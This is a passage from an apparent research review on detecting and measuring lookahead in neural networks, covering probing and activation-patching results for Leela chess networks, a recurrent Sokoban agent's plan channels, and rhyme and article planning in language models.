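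The method worked on a toy problem in which a network had to predict how many cells would be alive after a few steps of the Game of Life, a grid simulation with fixed rules. The decoder recovered the intermediate steps fairly well, with average correlations between 0.73 and 0.93 depending on the setup. In chess, it mostly produced the current board with seemingly random pieces added or missing. Some layers decoded to legal queen moves, but not consistently.

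This doesn't contradict the Leela results. The two networks have different architectures, and the decoder could succeed only if the network stored complete future boards in the format of its input. There is little reason for a network to do that. To choose the knight sacrifice, it needs to represent that a rook on h4 would give mate, but not where every other piece would stand. Jenner and colleagues probed for only a single square, and the architecture gave them a reason to look for it in a particular place. A failed probe for future states may therefore mean only that the probe targeted the wrong description of the future.

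### The fifth and seventh moves

*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) extended the experiments on the same network to the fifth and seventh moves, which are the player's third and fourth turns.

Longer lines differ in more ways, so Cruz sorted the puzzles by which moves land on the same square. Each type has one digit per move. Moves to the same square share a digit, and each new square gets the next digit. The example puzzle is type 112 because its first two moves land on g6 and its third lands on h4. In type 1123456, the first two moves share a square and each later move lands on a new one.

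Cruz trained probes to predict the target square of each successive move in puzzles of type 1123456. Their accuracy fell for more distant moves, and for the seventh it was only slightly better than on a random network. Patching gave similar results. The fifth move's square mattered in most types of puzzle, while the effect of the seventh was small, though usually not zero. Cruz concludes that the seventh move is near the limit of the network's lookahead.

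This is the closest published result to a depth profile for a chess network, but several things besides lookahead affect its shape. One is the choice of labels. Cruz scored the probes against the best line of play, but selected seven-move puzzles by requiring Leela to favour the correct move only for the first three moves. If Leela represented a different seventh move, the probe would be marked wrong even though the network had looked that far ahead. Long puzzles are also rare, and Cruz found only about 2,200 with seven moves, even after loosening the requirement that the weak network fail and dropping the requirement that the opponent's reply be obvious.

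Probe accuracy doesn't fall smoothly with distance. In puzzles of type 12345, the fourth move, made by the opponent, was harder to read than the fifth, made by the player. Probes could find the opponent's moves, but patching the squares of those moves had no clear effect, so a profile built from probes alone would include information that may not affect the network's choice of move. It makes sense to keep separate profiles for the player's moves and the opponent's.

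The type of puzzle also makes a large difference. Cruz compared how much patching the fifth move's square hurt in three types that begin the same way:

| Type | What happens on moves three to five | Effect of patching the fifth move's square |
|---|---|---|
| 11223 | The opponent captures the piece that just moved, then the player moves elsewhere | Strong |
| 11234 | All three moves land on different squares | Moderate |
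| 11233 | The player captures the piece that the opponent just moved | Weak |

The same ordering appears for the third move and, less clearly, for the seventh. Perhaps recapturing is so routine that the network doesn't need to store much about it. The average depth over a set of puzzles would change with the mix of types, even if the network stayed the same, so a comparison between checkpoints would need to use the same puzzles each time and preferably report each type separately.

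L12H12 also carries information from the fifth move's square to the first move's square, and in a few puzzle types from the seventh. It matters more in puzzles that end in checkmate, while a neighbouring head, L12H17, matters more in the others. A researcher who monitored only L12H12 might miss a change in how the network handles positions without a mate.

Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, report behavioural results for a different network, the newer and larger Leela model BT4. They tested it on checkmate puzzles of increasing length, again without search. This is the simplest form of depth-graded test. Chess players count only the winner's turns, so a "mate in 3" ends on the fifth move when both players' moves are counted, as they are here.

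| Puzzle | Move that gives mate | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|---|
| Mate in 1 | 1st | 99.6% |
| Mate in 2 | 3rd | 97.0% |
| Mate in 3 | 5th | 89.0% |
| Mate in 4 | 7th | 77.6% |
| Mate in 5 | 9th | 70.7% |

Accuracy falls steadily, with no sudden drop after the seventh move. BT4 may look further ahead than the older network. But it could also find many of the correct moves without looking ahead to the mate, for instance because the move that starts the mating attack also wins a queen two turns later. The behavioural test can't separate these explanations. Someone would have to run Cruz's measurements on BT4 with the same puzzles and check whether the ninth move's square affects the first move.

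### Does Leela compare different lines?

The results so far concern a single line of play, but search requires several candidates. Cruz looked for evidence of a second line in puzzles where Leela gave each of two first moves a probability of at least 30%. Each first move had to lead to a clear reply and a clear third move, and the player's moves across the two lines had to land on four different squares. Only about 600 of 4 million Lichess puzzles met all the conditions.

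If the network compares the two lines, A and B, then damaging its stored information about the third move of line B should make the network more likely to choose the first move of line A. Cruz found that this often happened, and that it worked in the other direction too. So the network can use information about the continuations of two rival moves in the same forward pass.

The effects were smaller than in the single-line experiments and varied with the type of puzzle. The samples were also small, with 36 to 111 puzzles in each type that Cruz reports.

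Lin and colleagues approximated BT4's layers with a large set of simpler features, with only 30 active per layer at each square, and measured how much removing each feature changed the probability of a move. They compared the 100 most influential features for each of BT4's top two moves. On average, the two sets shared 7% of their combined features. When BT4 gave one move a much higher probability than the other, the overlap was under 2%. So BT4 computes the two moves along largely separate paths.

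Together these results make it likely that the networks evaluate several options in parallel, but they don't show search in the full sense. Cruz's experiment shows that the continuation of each line affects the choice, but not how the network generates the lines or what it compares when it chooses. Lin and colleagues measured overlap between first moves, which could have separate features even if the network doesn't represent what follows them.

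### Calculation or familiar patterns

Pattern recognition could also explain all of these measurements, without Leela calculating anything. Experienced players recognise the combination in the example on sight, and consider the knight sacrifice on g6 when the king is on h8, the queen covers g8 and a rook can reach the h-file. A network that had memorised this pattern would also have to check whether the rook can use h4. Disrupting h4 would therefore hurt it just as much, and a probe could read the rook's move from its activations. Cruz acknowledges that the experiments can't settle whether the network plans or matches sophisticated patterns.

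A pattern of this kind still counts as lookahead under the definition used here, because information about a possible later move affects the present one. But a network that calculates should cope with combinations it has never met, while one that relies on stored patterns should fail on combinations those patterns don't cover. During training, patterns might also disappear one at a time, leaving most tests unaffected, while damage to a general mechanism would show up in many kinds of position at once.

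Some evidence points to general components. L12H12 and the piece-movement heads perform similar functions across thousands of positions. Cruz also found that L12H12 responds to the same arrangement of squares whether it occurs on moves one to three or moves three to five, although a few puzzle types are exceptions. We wouldn't particularly expect a network that had learned each combination separately to reuse components this way. But general components could still handle only a limited set of patterns. A more direct test would be to remove one tactical pattern from the training data and see whether the network still finds it.

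Nobody has yet described the whole algorithm. Lin and colleagues came closest by tracing the example puzzle through BT4. While the network is choosing the knight's move, features for an attacking rook are active on h4, where no rook stands, and later features pass this information to g6. This matches what Jenner and colleagues found in the older network and fills in more of the steps. But the account covers only one position and relies on features that only approximately reproduce the network's layers. It also doesn't explain how the network picks the rook's move to h4 from all the moves White could make after the capture.

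## Sokoban: reading a whole plan from a recurrent agent

The chess experiments recovered individual squares from a line of play. In Sokoban, researchers have read entire routes from an agent's activations and watched those routes grow. They have also made the agent follow different routes and traced many of the weights that compute them.

### The puzzle and the agent

A Sokoban player pushes boxes onto target squares on a small grid. The player can push only one box at a time and can't pull, so a box in a corner is stuck and a box against a wall can only slide along it. Some pushes earn a reward but make the level impossible to finish. Suppose there is a target in the mouth of a corridor with a box beside it, and a second box and target at the far end. Pushing the near box onto its target earns a point but blocks the way to the second box and target.

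The experiments mostly use levels with four boxes and four targets on an eight-by-eight board. Earlier trained agents had failed to solve the medium and hard levels.

The agent is a DRC (deep repeated ConvLSTM), a design that Guez and colleagues introduced in 2019. It is recurrent, so it carries an internal state from one step to the next. This state has the same layout as the board. Each of the agent's three layers stores 32 numbers for every square, so the state consists of 96 board-sized grids, called channels. A layer updates each square mainly from the square itself and its eight neighbours, using the same weights everywhere. Before each move, the agent runs all three layers three times, and each run is called a tick.

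Training was model-free, meaning the agent learned from rewards alone, without a game simulator, a search program or training to predict the next board.

The behaviour of DRC agents already suggested planning, because they solve more levels when given thinking steps at the start. In the agent that Taufeeque and colleagues trained, six thinking steps raised the success rate on medium levels by 4.7%.

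### A plan stored as a map

*Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) looks for a plan inside such an agent by asking two questions about every square of the board. From which direction will the agent next step onto it? In which direction will the agent next push a box off it? Each answer is up, down, left, right or never, and the researchers took the correct answers from the rest of the episode.

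Their linear probes received the 32 activations that one layer stores at a square and had to predict the answer for that square. Baseline probes received the contents of the same square on the raw board. Since the answer for most squares is "never", a probe could be very accurate without finding a single push. Bush and colleagues therefore used the F1 score, which is high only if a probe finds most of the true cases and raises few false alarms, and averaged it over the five answers. They also tried probes that received a three-by-three patch. The scores for the second layer were:

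| What the probe predicts | Squares it receives | Score from activations | Score from raw board |
|---|---|---|---|
| Box pushes | 1 | 0.93 | 0.25 |
| Box pushes | 9 | 0.95 | 0.52 |
| Agent's steps | 1 | 0.86 | 0.23 |
| Agent's steps | 9 | 0.89 | 0.46 |

The wider patch improved the baseline a lot but barely improved the probes on activations, which suggests that the agent stores its plan for each square in the activations at that square.

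The raw-board baseline is a lenient present-state control. A probe that receives nine squares usually can't tell where the nearest target is, while the activations at a square may contain information from the whole board. Part of the gap between the baseline and the activation probe could therefore reflect facts about the present layout, such as which squares lie between a box and a target. The evidence that these activations work as a plan comes mainly from experiments that changed them.

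Bush and colleagues also tested a more obvious description of a plan, as a list of actions, by training probes to predict each of the agent's next ten actions. Even with a whole layer's activations, these probes did only modestly better than probes on the raw board. The agent seems to store its plan by place rather than by time, like a map with arrows on it. A researcher who tried only the list might have concluded that the agent barely looks ahead. But the arrows don't show when each push will happen, so to measure depth, a researcher has to wait for the episode to finish and count the steps.

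### How the plan grows

The predicted pushes form connected paths between boxes and targets when drawn on the board. Bush and colleagues followed these paths from tick to tick in levels they designed for the purpose. Some paths grew forward from a box and others grew backward from a target until they met, and several often grew at once. The agent also abandoned routes that would not work. In one level, it first planned to push a box down a corridor, which would have cut the agent off from another box and target. Within a few ticks, it switched to a longer route that avoided the corridor. In other levels, the agent planned to push two boxes to the same target and then redirected one of them.

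Paths appeared even when the researchers removed the agent from the board. When they added a wall across a planned route, the agent formed a new one. When they removed a wall to open a shortcut, the agent used it in some levels and missed it in others, perhaps because it treats a finished route as settled. These are selected examples, so they show what the agent can do but not how often it does it.

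In a more systematic test, Bush and colleagues gave the agent five thinking steps (15 ticks) at the start of 1,000 episodes. The probes' scores rose over these ticks, which means the represented plan came closer to what the agent eventually did.

They also built levels around the corridor trap, with corridors of 2, 6, 10 and 14 squares. If the agent extends a path backward from the far end, it should need more time for longer corridors. It needed zero, one, two and three thinking steps, respectively, to solve at least half of the levels at each length. This depth-graded test shows that the agent's planning depth depends on how long it can compute before it moves, so a figure for its depth means little without the number of ticks.

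### Making the agent take the longer route

To test whether the represented plan controls behaviour, Bush and colleagues wrote a different plan into the agent. They added the probe's weights for a chosen answer to the activations at a square, the same kind of edit that Nanda and colleagues used on Othello-GPT.

The researchers built 200 levels in which the agent could walk to the boxes by a short or a long route, and 200 in which it could push a box to a target by a short or a long route. Without intervention, the agent takes the short route. The researchers added the probe's weights for "never" along the short route and its weights for the appropriate direction at the start of the long one. They counted a success only if the agent then solved the level by the long route. For comparison, they repeated the edits with weights of similar size from untrained probes.

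| Layer edited | Long path for the agent | Same, random weights | Long route for a box | Same, random weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The random weights succeeded surprisingly often, and their success varied widely from one probe to another. Perhaps almost any disturbance along the short route can divert the agent from it. The trained weights still did much better, especially in layer 3.

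Another experiment by Bush and colleagues comes closer to testing lookahead. The agent solved none of 200 levels with the corridor trap unless it got thinking steps. The researchers edited the activations only at the square at the mouth of the corridor, so that they indicated the agent would later step there on its way in. In layer 2, this edit was highly successful at making the agent push the near box out of the way and solve the level. Information about a later step changed the agent's current push, although that step was only a few moves away.

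### Fifty steps ahead

Taufeeque and colleagues tested their agent on hard levels from the standard collection instead of levels built for the experiment. They excluded the first five steps of each episode, when the plan is still forming. Their box probe predicted more than 90% of pushes 50 steps before they happened.

These 50 steps aren't comparable to the fifth or seventh move in chess, because Sokoban has no opponent and many of the steps are just walking. Still, the plan extends past the rough horizon of 33 steps for the discount factor of 0.97 that both teams used, at which a reward 50 steps away keeps 22% of its weight.

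To test whether the agent uses the plan, Taufeeque and colleagues changed the activations $h$ at a square by the smallest amount that would raise the probe's score for a chosen direction to a fixed level $\alpha$:

$$h' = h + \frac{p}{\lVert p \rVert^2}\,\max(0,\ \alpha - h \cdot p)$$

Here $p$ is the probe's list of weights for that direction. If the score $h \cdot p$ is already above $\alpha$, it doesn't change; otherwise it becomes exactly $\alpha$. They also set the scores of the other directions to zero, then checked whether the agent's action changed as intended.

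| Probe | F1 score | Edits that worked, average | Edits that worked, best case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direction of box pushes | 86.4% | 49.3% | 82.5% |
| Direction of agent's steps | 72.3% | 7.1% | 20.7% |
| Next box to move | 74.2% | 5.5% | 15.1% |
| Next target to fill | 54.3% | 4.6% | 13.2% |

The best-case measure for box pushes counts an edit as successful if at least one of the three alternative directions works. Taufeeque and colleagues added it because the agent tended not to follow edits that would obviously have lost the level, such as pushing a box against a wall it would later have to leave.

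The next-box results again show that a probe can read information that has little effect on behaviour. The result for the agent's own steps is more puzzling, because similar edits succeeded more than 90% of the time in Bush and colleagues' levels. Those levels had two clear walking routes, and the edits continued throughout the episode and also blocked the shorter one. On hard levels, the planned box pushes largely determine where the agent has to walk, so changing only the walking plan may leave the agent with the same reason to take its original route.

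Neither set of edits shows that the agent has a planning depth of 50. Taufeeque and colleagues edited the square where the box or agent was at that moment, so their results show that the agent's representation of its next push controls that push, but not that a planned push 50 steps away affects the current one. When they imposed a roundabout plan and then stopped editing, the agent usually worked out a better plan and followed it. A direct test of depth would change a distant part of the planned path, leave the nearby part alone and check whether the next move changes.

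A high probe score doesn't mean the plan is good. The probes are trained to predict what the agent will do, so an agent that consistently carries out bad plans could get a high score. Taufeeque and colleagues also trained a ResNet, a network without any memory between steps. Its box probe scored 84.5% and predicted pushes 50 steps ahead with 80% accuracy, yet the ResNet solved only 59% of medium levels, compared with 77% for the DRC agent. In a smaller DRC with one layer that runs once per step, the probe was worse at predicting distant pushes, and the agent did worse on levels that require long plans.

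### Walking in circles to think

The DRC agent sometimes walks in a circle without touching a box. Taufeeque and colleagues call this behaviour pacing and argue that the agent does it to gain time for computation, even though each step reduces its reward by 0.1.

They recorded 13,702 such cycles on medium levels. Most began in the first five steps, when a bad push can ruin a level and the plan is still incomplete. On hard levels, the box probe scored 51% at the start of a cycle, compared with 68% at the same point in episodes without one. The score then improved by 0.96 percentage points per step during cycles and by 0.60 outside them. The plan also grew faster during cycles, by 2.03 squares per step compared with 1.37.

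If the agent paces in cycles to gain time to think, giving it that time without requiring it to move should make pacing unnecessary. Six thinking steps at the start eliminated about 75% of the early cycles. When the researchers instead replaced each cycle with the same number of thinking steps, the agent then followed its original route for at least 30 steps in at least 60% of levels. Retraining the agent with a way to wait that carried a smaller penalty also supported this explanation. Some cycles may still be accidents, since the plan improved much more during some cycles than others.

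Pacing also makes it harder to choose when to measure depth. A probe at the first step may find a short, poor plan even though the agent will improve it before pushing a box. A probe just before the first push would measure something closer to the plan the agent acts on.

### How the network builds a path

Probes can show a plan growing but not what makes it grow. *Interpreting learned search* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) explained much of this growth by examining the weights of the same DRC agent. The researchers inspected all 96 channels and classified 59 as path channels, which together hold the plan. For example, a box-down channel is active at squares from which the agent will push a box down.

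These channels contain more than the current board. A linear model given both the current board and the agent's future moves predicted the activations of the box channels with a correlation of 66%. With only the current board, the correlation was below 20% for every channel.

Suppose a box has to move several squares down and several squares right to reach a target, and nothing is in the way. The network first activates path channels around both the box and the target, creating short fragments of possible routes.

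It then lengthens the fragments with plan-extension kernels, which are small grids of weights that determine how activation at one square affects neighbouring squares. If the box-down channel is active at a square, a forward kernel activates the same channel one square below, where the box would land. A backward kernel activates it one square above, where the box could have come from. Weaker kernels create turns by passing activation between channels, for example from box-down to box-right. Together, these kernels act as a learned model of what a push does. Other signals stop extending a path when it reaches a target or an obstacle.

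The same kernels remove paths that fail. Walls produce negative activation, which the kernels carry back along the path. In one 20-by-20 level, a path growing from the target went up from a junction, turned and hit a wall. Negative activation spread back to the junction and weakened that branch, so another branch could grow and connect to the box. When the researchers forced the activation at the wall to be positive, the network kept the bad path and extended it through the wall.

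They then tried the same edit on 512 levels, in places where part of a path had weakened sharply next to a negative square. The edit prevented the weakening in 85% of cases for channels that store distant moves, but only 49% for channels that store near ones. The lower figure is not surprising, because negative activation has other uses in the near channels.

In the example with the box, the path that goes down first and the path that goes right first may both reach the target. The network chooses through competition, because at each square, the channels for different directions suppress each other. A toy calculation shows how this can turn a slight preference into a decision. Suppose two directions have strengths $a$ and $b$, and each round adds half of the difference to the stronger one and subtracts it from the weaker one:

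$$a' = a + \tfrac{1}{2}(a-b), \qquad b' = b + \tfrac{1}{2}(b-a)$$

The gap doubles each round, so a lead of 0.04 becomes 0.64 after four rounds. In the real network, the weights slightly favour down over right, which can break a tie. When the researchers removed the weights that connect the two directions, both routes stayed active.

To turn the route into a move, the network copies the box's path into channels for the agent's movement, shifted by one square because the agent has to stand behind the box. Other channels pick out the direction at the agent's current square, which becomes the next action. After the agent moves, the new view of the board erases the completed part of the path.

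To test whether the path channels carry the plan from step to step, the researchers replaced the channels' activations with what the network would have computed from the previous board alone, starting from an empty state. The channels could still respond to a recent board but kept no memory of earlier steps. This reduced the share of medium levels that the agent solved by 57.6%. Doing the same to the 37 other channels reduced it by only 10.5%. Removing the memory of 37 randomly chosen path channels still reduced the solve rate by 41.3%, so the difference isn't just due to the number of channels.

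### Separate channels for near and distant moves

Some path channels mainly store moves in the next 10 steps or so, while others store moves about 10 to 50 steps away. The network needs both when two boxes have to pass through the same square in different directions. Suppose the agent is about to push one box right from that square and will push another down from it 20 steps later. The short-term box-right channel is active first and suppresses the short-term box-down channel. Meanwhile, a long-term box-down channel stores the later push, which isn't erased because the competition between directions affects only short-term channels. Once the first box has passed, the suppression ends and the later push moves into the short-term box-down channel.

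This measures planning depth more directly than a trained probe does. If a network began to lose its distant plans, activity in the long-term channels might weaken while the short-term channels stayed the same. A researcher could see this without training a new probe on every checkpoint, which would make it unclear whether the network or the probe had changed.

A trained probe can also rely on channels that only correlate with the plan. In the 2025 work, Taufeeque and colleagues found that edits to the labelled box channels worked in 86.3% of cases, compared with 82.5% for the earlier box probe. The advantage was much larger for the agent's own movement, where the success rates were 53.2% and 20.7%.

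The researchers labelled the channels by hand, but a network with different starting weights may use different channels. They therefore wrote a program that classifies a channel by how well it predicts moves at different distances. In five separately trained agents, including the original, it found between 26 and 33 short-term channels and between 2 and 5 long-term ones. The program is imperfect, with an F1 score of 73.7% for finding the box and agent channels that the researchers had labelled by hand.

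Reading a channel also doesn't show whether the distant part of the plan affects the present move. The memory experiment doesn't answer this either, because it removed near and distant plans together. A better test would remove the memory of only the long-term channels and check whether the next push changes.

### Why long paths fade

The kernels also help explain why the agent's plans are limited in length. In the earlier work, Taufeeque and colleagues adapted the agent to larger boards by replacing its final layers, which accept only 10-by-10 boards, including the outer wall. The adapted agent solved simple zigzag levels up to 15 by 15 but failed on larger ones, however many thinking steps it got. The later analysis showed that a path's activation fades as the path gets longer, and on large boards the path can't extend beyond about 10 to 15 squares.

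Multiplying the kernels that update the agent's internal state by 1.2 made the paths last longer. With this one change, the agent solved zigzag levels up to 25 by 25 and a 40-by-40 version of the dead-end level. With a multiplier of 1.4, however, the plan on the 40-by-40 board got stuck in a loop and other activations changed chaotically.

A small change in the weights can have a large effect because it compounds with each square added to the path. Suppose a path's strength starts at 1, falls by 10% with each square, and the path disappears when its strength drops below 0.2. The path lasts for 15 squares. If the strength falls by only 5% per square, the path lasts for 31. The real network is more complicated, but the example suggests how training could shorten planning depth without obviously affecting ordinary scores. Slightly weaker kernels might still handle the usual small boards and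 fail only when a level requires a long path.

### Search, or one plan that keeps improving?

Bush and colleagues interpret the growing paths as a form of search that runs forward from boxes and backward from targets in parallel. In their 2024 paper, Taufeeque and colleagues concluded, with low confidence, that the agent was not searching. They had seen it change its plan but had not found two plans represented at once, or a value attached to each plan. The number of thinking steps a level required was only weakly related to the number of positions that A\*, a standard search algorithm, had to examine. The agent could have been improving a single plan.

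The later mechanism rules out the simplest version of that explanation. Two routes for the same box can be active together, and the network's weights make them compete. The network can also weaken routes that run into walls. The earlier attempt to find a separate value for each plan may have failed because the strength of the path itself represents the plan's value.

This is still an unusual kind of search. The network works out a route for each box separately and doesn't represent complete future boards. It compares pieces of routes and can commit to one before it has found a full solution. Whether to call this search depends on whether path strength counts as an evaluation of the outcome.

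One experiment shows that path strength differs from expected reward. The researchers started the network with two unfinished routes to the same target, one 13 squares long and the other 7, each needing two more squares to connect. The network chose the longer route because that route's activation was stronger when it connected. When the longer route needed three more squares and the shorter one needed two, the network chose the shorter one. The agent usually prefers short routes because they connect sooner, not because it subtracts a penalty for every step.

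Path strength doesn't appear to follow the discounted reward or include the penalty per step, so a researcher trying to detect a shorter training horizon can't estimate the discount factor from it. A lower discount factor might change how far paths grow or which channels store them, but no one has tested this in the DRC agent.

Several parts of the algorithm remain unexplained. The researchers could not label 21 channels, and they don't know how the agent decides when to switch from one box to another. Moving the agent by one square, or slightly changing the shape of an obstacle, sometimes changes the plan for no apparent reason. The detailed account also covers only DRC agents in Sokoban, where the network's internal state has the same layout as the puzzle. A language model has no such map where a researcher could look for the next part of a plan.

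## Language models: planning a rhyme before writing the line

Researchers can look for evidence of planning in rhyming couplets because the second line has to end on a word that rhymes with the end of the first. They know roughly where that word will come and what it will sound like before the model writes the line. The model could write word by word and find a rhyme only when it reaches the end, which researchers call improvising. Or it could pick the rhyme first and choose the earlier words to lead up to it.

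### The carrot and the rabbit

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) examines how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from Anthropic, continues a couplet that begins "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". The model wrote the second line "His hunger was like a starving rabbit".

To see how the model produced "rabbit", the researchers trained a second network that approximates the model's internal calculations with 30 million features. A feature is a number that is zero on most text and often becomes nonzero (active) for a recognisable concept, such as a word or a sound. The researchers then worked backwards from "rabbit" to find which features had raised its probability and at which token each was active.

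Features important to the rhyme were already active at the line break, before the model began the second line. Features for the sound of "grab it" activated features for two candidates, "rabbit" and "habit", and the "rabbit" features later made the model more likely to write that word. The researchers had expected the model to improvise, combining features for sound and meaning at the last word.

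To test whether the model plans a rhyme before writing the line, Lindsey and colleagues suppressed the "rabbit" and "habit" features and activated a feature for "green" that they had found in another poem. They intervened at one token at a time, and the line's final word changed only when they intervened at the line break. In a random sample of 25 poems, activating "rabbit" or "green" made the model end its line with that word 70% of the time, even in poems where the word didn't rhyme.

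The effect on the earlier words matters more for lookahead. The "rabbit" features also helped produce "like", three words before "rabbit", by activating features for comparisons. When the researchers suppressed "rabbit", the line became "His hunger was a powerful habit", with no comparison. The planning depth in the carrot couplet is therefore at least three words. In another poem, activating "green" changed the whole line from "Illuminating the peaceful night" to "Upon the meadow's verdant green".

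Lindsey and colleagues found features for planned words in about half of the poems they examined. In the other half, the model may not have planned, or the second network may have lacked a feature for the planned word, so the figure doesn't measure how often Haiku plans. Their method satisfactorily explained only about a quarter of all the prompts they tried, across all subjects. They present the published cases as proof that such mechanisms exist and make no claim about how common they are.

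In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) repeated the carrot couplet test on a newer model, Claude Opus 4.6, with a different method. They trained one copy of the model to describe an activation in English and another to turn the description back into an activation. The description of the activation at the line break mentioned a rabbit. They edited this description, changing "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese". They then converted the original and edited descriptions back into activations and added the difference to the model's activation at the line break.

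The model then ended the line with "mouse" or "house" about half the time, as in "His hunger was like a ferocious mouse". Some of the lines were odd, such as one that ended with "a mouse in a house of a cat". The English descriptions can contain invented details, so the evidence for a plan comes mainly from the changed rhymes.

### Forward and backward planning

In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, Hanna and Ameisen (2026) say that a model plans only if an internal representation causes it to write a particular later word, which they call forward planning. The same representation must also cause the model to write earlier words that prepare for that word, which they call backward planning.

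Suppose a model continues "The capital of Texas" with "is Austin". It may already represent "Austin" when it reads "Texas", and removing that representation may stop it from writing "Austin". That would be forward planning but not backward planning, because the model would write "is" whatever the capital was. Only backward planning counts as lookahead here, because it requires information about a later word to affect the choice of the current one.

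A successful probe does not show that either condition is met. Hanna and Ameisen point out that if a model always writes 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on, a probe could easily predict the later numbers, even though the model needs no plan to write them.

The main example is the choice between "a" and "an". A model reads "Someone who handles financial records is" and should continue with "an accountant". "A" is far more common than "an" in English, so a model that goes by frequency will get the article wrong. The model has to work out the noun first to get it right. In the open model Qwen-3 14B, features for "accountant" are active while the model is still choosing the article. These features activate others that favour "an", and the model writes "an" and then "accountant".

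Hanna and Ameisen ran this test on five Qwen-3 models. All of them got more than 80% of the "a" cases right. On the "an" cases, the models with 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters always wrote "a", those with 4 and 8 billion did better, and the one with 14 billion got more than 80% right. In a similar task about counting dogs, models with fewer than 14 billion parameters could work out how many were left but still wrote "there are 1 dog", so the smaller models' errors didn't always come from failing to find the answer.

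The researchers then changed the features for the planned noun. When a model had correctly written "an", setting these features to zero made "an" less likely. When it had failed, multiplying them by five made "an" much more likely, even in the 4B and 8B models. Multiplying random features didn't help. These changes had little effect on the "a" cases, presumably because the models write "a" by default.

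The "accountant" feature influences the choice of "an" mostly through other features, such as those that favour "an". It could instead have raised the probability of "an" directly, just because the two words often occur together, so Hanna and Ameisen repeated the experiment with all the other features frozen to isolate this direct effect. The effects were much weaker, and boosting the features now did harm as often as it helped. A model might also treat "an accountant" as one long word, but that is less plausible for "is 1 dog", where the same kind of planning occurs.

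The mid-sized models, 4B and 8B, seem to have the planning mechanism but use it unreliably. Far fewer of their planning features were active when they got a case requiring "an" wrong than when they got one right.

A probe can also decode the upcoming word while the model is choosing the article. In *How Do Language Models Represent and Use Phonological Information for Allomorph Selection?* (2026), the correct word was among the probe's top five predictions about 90% of the time in late layers, far more often than for comparable random tokens. But the researchers kept only examples where the model's own top predictions were right for both the article and the next word, so the probe was tested only on the easier cases. In all of these experiments, the planned word comes immediately after the article, so they show a planning depth of only one word.

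### Qwen-3 finds its rhymes late

Couplets require a longer plan. Hanna and Ameisen had the Qwen-3 models complete 985 couplets, given the first line of each. The 14B model produced a full rhyme about 60% of the time, or about 80% counting words that share only a vowel sound, such as "craze" and "page".

They traced how the 14B model continued "Fury burns where calm once stayed" with "Hope flickers where the shadows laid". The model began the second line with little sign of a plan. Partway through, features that signal the approaching end of a line became active. These made the model attend to the end of the first line and copy features for the "-ayed" sound, which eventually led to "laid". A model that works this way mostly looks back at the first line when a rhyme is due.

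To test for forward planning, Hanna and Ameisen suppressed the rhyme features at the end of the first line and activated those from another couplet. The larger models switched to the new rhyme about 40% of the time, a fairly high rate given that they rhyme only about 60% of the time without the intervention.

The test for backward planning compared the line the model wrote under this intervention with its original line. If the model had built the new line around the new rhyme, it should produce that rhyme more often when finishing the new line than when finishing the original. The researchers removed the last word from both lines and had the model fill it in, with the intervention still on. The model produced the new rhyme about equally often in both. The results for the 8B and 14B models slightly favoured backward planning, but Hanna and Ameisen conclude that even large models seldom plan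 far ahead in couplets.

The researchers found some planning over short phrases. In a few couplets, the 14B model had a feature that favoured "night" before the model wrote "in the night". When the researchers activated features like this one in the middle of simple children's stories, the models sometimes wrote a whole phrase leading up to the favoured word, such as "had a recurring dream". Larger models did this more often, though the result depended on how strongly the researchers activated the feature.

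Hanna and Ameisen suggest that models learn to plan for one kind of task at a time, starting with those that reduce the training loss most. If so, a checkpoint that stopped planning rhymes might still plan ahead when choosing between "a" and "an", and testing one ability would provide little evidence about the other.

### A readable rhyme that the model doesn't use

In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) compared how well a probe can read the coming rhyme with how much the model uses that information. They tested 14 open models from the Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3 families, ranging from 0.6 billion to 70 billion parameters.

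Each model completed 1,200 couplets, and linear probes were trained to predict the rhyming word from the activations at a single token. The probes did well at the line break, although the rhyme came eight tokens later on average. As a control, similar probes were trained on ordinary text. Their accuracy fell steadily with distance to the predicted word, and at eight tokens they did no better than guessing from word frequencies. So the result on couplets can't be explained just by activations generally containing information about distant words.

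In larger models, the information was also more concentrated at the line break. Ma and Rui measured how much better a probe did there than at the first word of the second line. In Gemma-3, the largest gap at any layer grew from 11 percentage points at 1B to 38 at 27B. In Qwen3 and Llama-3, models up to 8B had no clear gap, but the largest model of each family did.

This still doesn't show that the models had chosen a rhyme, because the prompt already contains the first line's last word. If that word is "fright" and the activations at the line break contain a copy of it, a probe could learn that models tend to rhyme "fright" with "night". The present-state control addresses the same problem in Othello. Here the control would be a probe that receives only the last word of the first line. Ordinary text doesn't work as a control, since it usually has no word that limits what comes eight tokens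 later.

Ma and Rui then tested whether the models use the information by activation patching. They wrote pairs of first lines that differed only in the last word, such as "fright" and "fear". While a model was completing the "fright" line, they replaced its activations at one token with those from the "fear" line and counted how often the new line rhymed with "fear". The table shows the results of replacing the activations in all layers at once.

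| Model | Rhyme switched after patching the last word | Rhyme switched after patching the line break |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 0.6B | 1% | 7% |
| Qwen3 32B | 76% | 1% |
| Gemma-3 1B | 37% | 1% |
| Gemma-3 12B | 90% | 0% |
| Gemma-3 27B | 85% | 67% |
| Llama-3 1B | 59% | 2% |
| Llama-3 70B | 75% | 2% |

Patching the line break had a large effect only in Gemma-3-27B. Qwen3 32B and Llama-3 70B also had readable rhyme information at the line break, but replacing it barely changed their rhymes. Both models took the rhyme from the last word of the first line.

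Patching one layer at a time showed where Gemma-3-27B moves the rhyme information from the last word to the line break. In the early layers, patching the activations at the last word changed the rhyme. Around layer 30 of 62, that effect dropped sharply and the effect of patching the line break rose, peaking at layer 33, where it redirected 63% of the rhymes.

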